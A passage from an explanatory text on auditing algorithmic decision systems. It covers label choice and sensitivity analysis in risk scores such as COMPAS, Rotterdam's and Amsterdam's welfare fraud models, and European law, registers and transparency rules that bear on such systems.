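Often several labels are defensible, and an auditor can find out how much depends on the choice. A bank, for example, has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, combine the predictions for different targets into a single score,

S = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + α₃ŷ₃,

where each ŷ is the prediction for one target on a common scale, and the weights α are at least zero and add up to 1. They then look for people whose selection depends on the weights. Some agencies already use such mixtures. A tool that helps Allegheny County prioritise homeless people for housing adds up the predicted chances of a stay in hospital for mental illness, a jail booking, and at least four emergency room visits.

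Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried the method on the synthetic version of the American hospital data, with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness as the targets. Changing the weights could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with about 1–2% when switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target. The share of selected patients who were Black also depended heavily on the target, as Obermeyer and colleagues had found.

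When there were places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have got a place under every set of weights. The researchers call these patients "stable points", and a hospital can defend choosing them more easily than choosing someone whose place depends on one particular weighting. The benefits agency could similarly start by investigating people who meet all three definitions, based on foreign logins, foreign tax addresses and children's departures from local schools.

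Agreement between targets doesn't show that any of them is right, since they may all understate illness in the same people. The researchers searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients and found they were 5% on total cost and 95% on chronic illness. This shows how much freedom the hospital has in choosing weights, but it isn't evidence that these weights measure need better than others.

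### How wrong would the labels have to be?

The range of 40% to 55% for the flagged claimants came from calculating the figure twice, once assuming that the 30 people nobody could trace had all stayed and once assuming that they had all left. This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a conclusion depends on something unknown. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) apply the idea to arrest records in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*.

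Researchers tested a finding in favour of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The finding was that Black and white defendants with the same score are re-arrested at similar rates. The researchers supposed that some white defendants reoffended without being caught, placed these hidden reoffenders at the scores where they would weaken the finding most, and counted how many it would take to overturn it. Just 20 are enough if they all have a score of 8 out of 10. If hidden reoffenders at each score can't exceed a tenth of the known ones, it takes 30.

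Such small numbers make equal re-arrest rates weak evidence of equal reoffending rates. They don't show that reoffending rates differ, because nobody knows how many white defendants escaped arrest or what their scores were.

The same method can weaken a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk that white offenders posed. The police had re-arrested 13,552 of the white offenders. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, in a pattern chosen to make the groups match, the apparent bias would no longer be statistically detectable. Those 1,001 would make up only 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended.

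Sensitivity analysis can also show that the data hardly constrain the answer. When reoffending is measured by arrests, COMPAS ranks a white reoffender above a white non-reoffender about 69% of the time. If another 5% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, the true figure could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If 12% did, white and Black defendants would be equally likely to reoffend, and the figure could be as low as 51%, barely better than chance, or as high as 84%. The auditor can narrow these ranges only by making assumptions about who gets caught.

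To simplify the mathematics, Fogliato and colleagues assume that the police arrest nobody by mistake and catch every Black reoffender. They call these assumptions implausible but show that the method still works if some Black reoffenders also escape arrest, in which case the number of hidden white reoffenders can represent how many more white than Black reoffenders escape. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends sensitivity analysis to data that are incomplete because an earlier policy determined whose outcomes were observed. It examines how influential such a policy would have to be to change a fairness result significantly.

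### Asking the people in the category

The tests described so far rely on the auditor knowing what to look for. Elstner and Potthast propose comparing the record a system uses about a person with a description that person writes for the same purpose. They argue that a bank that asks how long applicants have been in their current job may be unfair to someone who has just changed employers, even if the question works well for most people. A letter from the applicant could explain the change.

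The method sorts the differences into three types: details that only the person gives, details that appear only in the record, and contradictions. In one example, the bank's record of a 21-year-old woman shows an overdrawn account, less than a year in her job, and a request for a loan to buy furniture or equipment. In her letter, she writes that she overdrew the account by 175 marks when she paid for a language course, and that the loan is for a computer and a filing cabinet for her part-time bookkeeping business. An annotator marks each extra detail, and the fidelity score is the number of marks, so a higher score means a worse match despite the name. The score in this example is 25.

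A language model invented that letter. Elstner and Potthast took 1,000 real loan records from the 1970s, had six language models write 30 letters for each, and told the models to make up plausible details. Two annotators then marked 47 of the letters. The experiment therefore shows that people can carry out the comparison, but not what real applicants would write. Real applicants would have a reason to leave out anything that might hurt their chances of getting the loan. There is also no agreed score at which a record becomes inadequate. A long letter can score badly just because it is long, and the count gives a trivial detail the same weight as one that should change the decision.

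The method seems more useful for finding missing facts than for scoring records. The benefits auditor could ask the people her reviewers cleared where they live and why they were logging in from abroad. If 40 of them mention caring for a sick relative, the agency learns that its definition needs an exception for temporary care. The auditor might never have thought of this reason when she drew up her list. She can check the claims against hospital letters or return tickets.

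### What no test can decide

Disagreement between careful reviewers who have all the facts is a good sign that a category hasn't been clearly defined. Suppose an agency's reviewers must decide whether a woman who spends half of each year with her daughter abroad still lives in the country. They know where she slept every night and still can't agree whether she has moved. A larger sample won't help, because the agency has never decided what living in the country means. Disagreement among people who rate offensive posts can be a sign of the same problem.

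A legislature can settle what counts as residence by choosing a rule, such as a minimum number of nights a year. This is harder for a word like "extremist", because people disagree about what makes someone an extremist as well as about where to draw the line. An auditor can report that officials apply the word inconsistently, but she can't determine from her data what they ought to mean by it.

Even a clear category that the agency measures perfectly may not justify the action. If all 2,000 flagged claimants have emigrated, the flag has a precision of 100%. But one of them may have fled with her children from a violent husband, and whether the agency should stop her payments depends on what the benefit is for.

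Coston and colleagues criticise checklists that ask developers whether they have taken every step needed before releasing a model, because the wording implies that the developers will release it. They would prefer developers to discuss whether a model is appropriate for the decision at all. The benefits agency could hold that discussion before it pays anyone to investigate 1,200 claimants.

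## Auditing systems in use, and who can change a category

The auditor who tested the rule about foreign logins had the agency's help. Outside auditors usually have to ask for everything they need, and agencies often refuse. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, tried to learn about Fraudcaster, software that cities and states buy to detect benefit fraud. Many agencies never replied. Others handed over contracts that required the supplier to test whether the software worked, but resisted releasing the test results, sometimes claiming they were confidential. The group still didn't have a complete list of the facts about claimants that the software used.

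### What an outside auditor needs

The table lists material that helps an auditor check whether a category measures the right thing. It also shows how much of this material Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained from two Dutch cities about models that selected people for welfare investigations.

| Material | What it can show | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition and meaning of the label | Whether the category fits its purpose | Yes | Yes |
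| Trained model | How each fact about a person changes the score | Yes, after long negotiations | Yes |
| Training data | Who is missing or over-represented | By accident, without the labels | Totals only |
| Outcomes for flagged people | How often a flag is right | Overall accuracy only | Totals only |
| Outcomes for unflagged people | How many cases the model misses | Overall rate of violations in a random sample | Totals only |

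An auditor also needs appeal records, which are often the only evidence an agency has about its mistakes. They are easy to misread because they leave out wrongly penalised people who don't appeal. Suppose an agency penalises 10,000 people, 600 of them wrongly. Its letters explain the reason for each penalty, so 10% of the wrongly penalised people appeal, and all 60 win. Another 40 people appeal without good grounds and lose. A second agency that penalises 10,000 people could also have 100 appeals and 60 wins but more wrong penalties, if a smaller share of the people it wrongly penalised appealed.

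At the second agency, 6,000 of the penalties are wrong. Its letters give only a code, and just 1% of people appeal, whether or not their penalty was right. This also leads to 60 successful appeals and 40 failed ones. The two agencies therefore have identical appeal figures, although 6% of penalties are wrong at the first and 60% at the second. At either agency, a critic could point to the 60% of appeals that succeed and claim that 60% of all decisions are wrong, and the agency could reply that 99.4% of its decisions stand.

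Appeals also reveal little about a wrong definition if the people who hear them have to apply that definition, as applicants for South Africa's grant found. The reasons people give for appealing can still point to a gap in the definition, even if the agency rejects their appeals. To estimate how often the agency is wrong, an auditor needs a random sample that includes people who didn't appeal.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

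From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries to obtain a model like this, its code and its training data. Rotterdam was the only city to release so much, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. But the city refused to share the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising it instead. The journalists found the individual records, without names, in the code behind the charts.

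The journalists then made two copies of these records, identical except that everybody was a man in one and a woman in the other, so any difference between the scores came from gender. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often as the men. Using the same method, the journalists found that it flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. When they changed several facts at once, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

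These tests show how the model treated people but not how often it was wrong about them, because the journalists didn't know which people had broken the rules. Some groups may have broken them more often. The altered records may also have described some unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler. But the training data gives a separate reason to doubt the scores of young people. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than anything else, and younger people scored higher.

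Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones. In a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken a rule. The city found that its model was 50% more accurate than choosing at random, which suggests that about 32% of the people it picked had broken one. The label doesn't show how many did so deliberately. The British government doesn't always make the distinction either. It told MPs that separating fraud from error "requires determining intent", which is expensive, so it lets each department decide whether to try, according to Civil Service World's *Government rejects call to share more fraud intel*.

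Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. As with payment errors in Universal Credit, the category "any breach" suits that purpose but is not suitable for deciding whose home to search.

The city suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. Auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have found the bias by examining the model's categories before using it. They are surely right about language, since nobody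 needs a copy of the model to see that counting poor Dutch against people will mainly affect migrants.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model in 2019 and took far more care. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, Smart Check, which screened new welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and consulted data protection officials and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved.

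Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on recent applications. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
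| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but on the other three measures non-Dutch applicants did worse. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because that spreads needless investigations evenly between groups.

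To narrow the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases that officials had found worth investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. For cases not worth investigating, they did the reverse. The gap almost disappeared. However, the model already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and the change made this worse. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

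In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the revised model. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The first model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. The revised model also increased the number of people sent to investigators, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

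The pilot was small, so the reversal is weak evidence about the model's fairness. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of both men and women, a 22% gap between them would still arise by chance nearly one time in five. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

### Who got a say in Amsterdam

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The city first presented its plan to the council in late 2021. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and leave out age, but the council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 its members wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3%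 of applications were fraudulent.

De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. But the 3% figure is a serious objection. Caseworkers had been flagging about 7% of people. If both figures apply to the same applicants, more than half of those flagged would be innocent even if the caseworkers caught everyone who committed fraud.

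The city went ahead anyway. Elected city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it, although some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam (2024), the city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly.

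After the pilot stopped, caseworkers went back to screening applications by themselves. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, so the bias did not end with the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision".

### Was the model at fault, or the category?

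The model flagged too many people partly because of the past cases it was trained on. Officials had found more than half of those cases worth investigating, so the model predicted problems far more often than they occur among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have corrected this by raising the threshold.

A higher threshold would not have fixed the category, because "worth investigating" is an official's opinion about what to do with an application rather than a fact about it, such as undeclared savings or a missing bank statement. That opinion may depend on how suspicious the official is, or how many investigators are free that week. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

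The bias tests relied on these opinions being correct. If officials were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, and one in ten of the flags they confirmed in that group was unjustified, the share of wrong flags in that group would rise from 33% to 40%, just above the Dutch figure. The first model would then have treated non-Dutch applicants worse on all four measures. Reweighting the cases could not reveal this, because it changes how much each label counts without checking whether the label is right.

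Amsterdam could have trained the model on what each investigation found, such as undeclared income or a missing document. Officials could then have matched the response to the problem, since a letter is enough to obtain a missing document. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the project itself and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

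### What European law can reach

An auditor who finds a wrong definition usually has no power to change it. Australia's Ombudsman, for example, could only recommend a change to the aged-care rules. A court can sometimes strike down a definition, as the High Court in Pretoria did with "income". But much of the European law on automated decisions concerns how an agency decides rather than what its categories mean.

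In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records from many agencies to find people with a raised risk of benefit, tax or labour fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life because it lacked adequate safeguards. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check them. The court did not decide whether the indicators identified fraud, and a government could try again with the same indicators and better safeguards.

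Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such decisions, people generally have a right to human review and to contest the result. In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

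Smart Check would probably still have fallen outside Article 22. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, explains that one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision. Where Article 22 does apply, it gives people a human reviewer but does not improve the category's definition.

Discrimination law can apply to the criteria themselves. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. Such law is little help when a definition is equally wrong for every group.

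The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few categories. One ban covers scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Another covers using only a profile of someone to predict that they will commit a crime. Rotterdam's model comes close to the second ban, but might fall outside it because many breaches of welfare rules are not crimes.

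The Act treats most systems that decide who gets public benefits as "high-risk", which gives their developers and users extra duties. Developers must, for example, examine their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to a requirement to consider construct validity. For welfare systems, however, developers generally assess their own compliance.

Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe how they will use it, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. A careful official could use the assessment to record that a label doesn't fit its purpose, but the Act's list of required contents does not include a test of whether the label fits.

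In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for high-risk systems that affect access to essential services will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The law also added two bans, but these concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains.

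A city that wants to use a welfare model will still have to complete an impact assessment, but the requirement will start about 16 months later than planned. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, notes that public bodies may cross-refer to their data protection assessments, and warns that this could narrow the new assessment to data protection risks. A narrower assessment would be less likely to catch a wrong definition. Even a separate assessment may not prevent the problem. Amsterdam completed both a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment for Smart Check, and still used a subjective label.

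### Public registers and impact assessments

Britain expects government bodies to publish a record of each algorithm they use in making decisions. In March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee reported 125 records, up from 33 a year earlier, and said that only 11 had mentioned fraud as of February, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). The department that runs the register admits it is incomplete. Its most senior official, Emran Mian, told MPs in January that he was fairly confident the register included most of the expected records, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He also said that each department decides what to withhold.

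A published record can still be misleading. Amsterdam last changed its register entry on Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot. The city lists the model as out of use, but still claims that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats nearly all groups more equally than the existing process does. The entry omits the pilot's results, which contradicted both claims.

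Under a directive Canada issued in 2019, a federal department that plans to automate a decision must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and publish the results. The answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system. Higher levels carry more requirements, including that a person make the final decision.

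The questions make officials consider harm before they use a system, and the answers give outsiders something to check later. But the department answers the questions itself, so an official who believes that every refused applicant was a fraudster will not report a problem with the label.

### Would publishing the criteria help fraudsters?

Mark Cheeseman, who heads Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, told MPs that publishing every check would give criminals "a guidebook" to defrauding the state. He especially opposed revealing which checks agencies don't make. His concern is reasonable, because emigrants who learn that three foreign logins will stop their payments can keep receiving them by logging in only twice.

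But this argument only supports hiding thresholds and detection methods, not what the category means. Knowing that a "fraud" label includes honest mistakes doesn't help anyone commit fraud. Claimants also can't make themselves older to get a lower score, so Rotterdam could have disclosed the effect of age without helping anyone cheat. Agencies can also publish error rates without revealing how they select people, and release most details of a model once they have stopped using it.

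Auditors can examine the remaining details in confidence. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving the journalists applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. A public auditor with the legal power to inspect the records would not have to trust the city's figures.

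The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar solution for trade secrets in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit-scoring company. If a company claims that explaining a score would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person who was scored may see.

People need to be given reasons for decisions even when a system is audited confidentially. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, told Feathers that people whose benefits an agency has cut can't challenge the decision unless they can identify the reason for it. Agencies may also refuse an audit unless a law requires one. Michigan's MiDAS software had led to thousands of people being wrongly accused of fraud. In 2021 more than 30 state legislators sponsored a bill to make the state hire an independent expert to audit it, but the bill never got out of committee.
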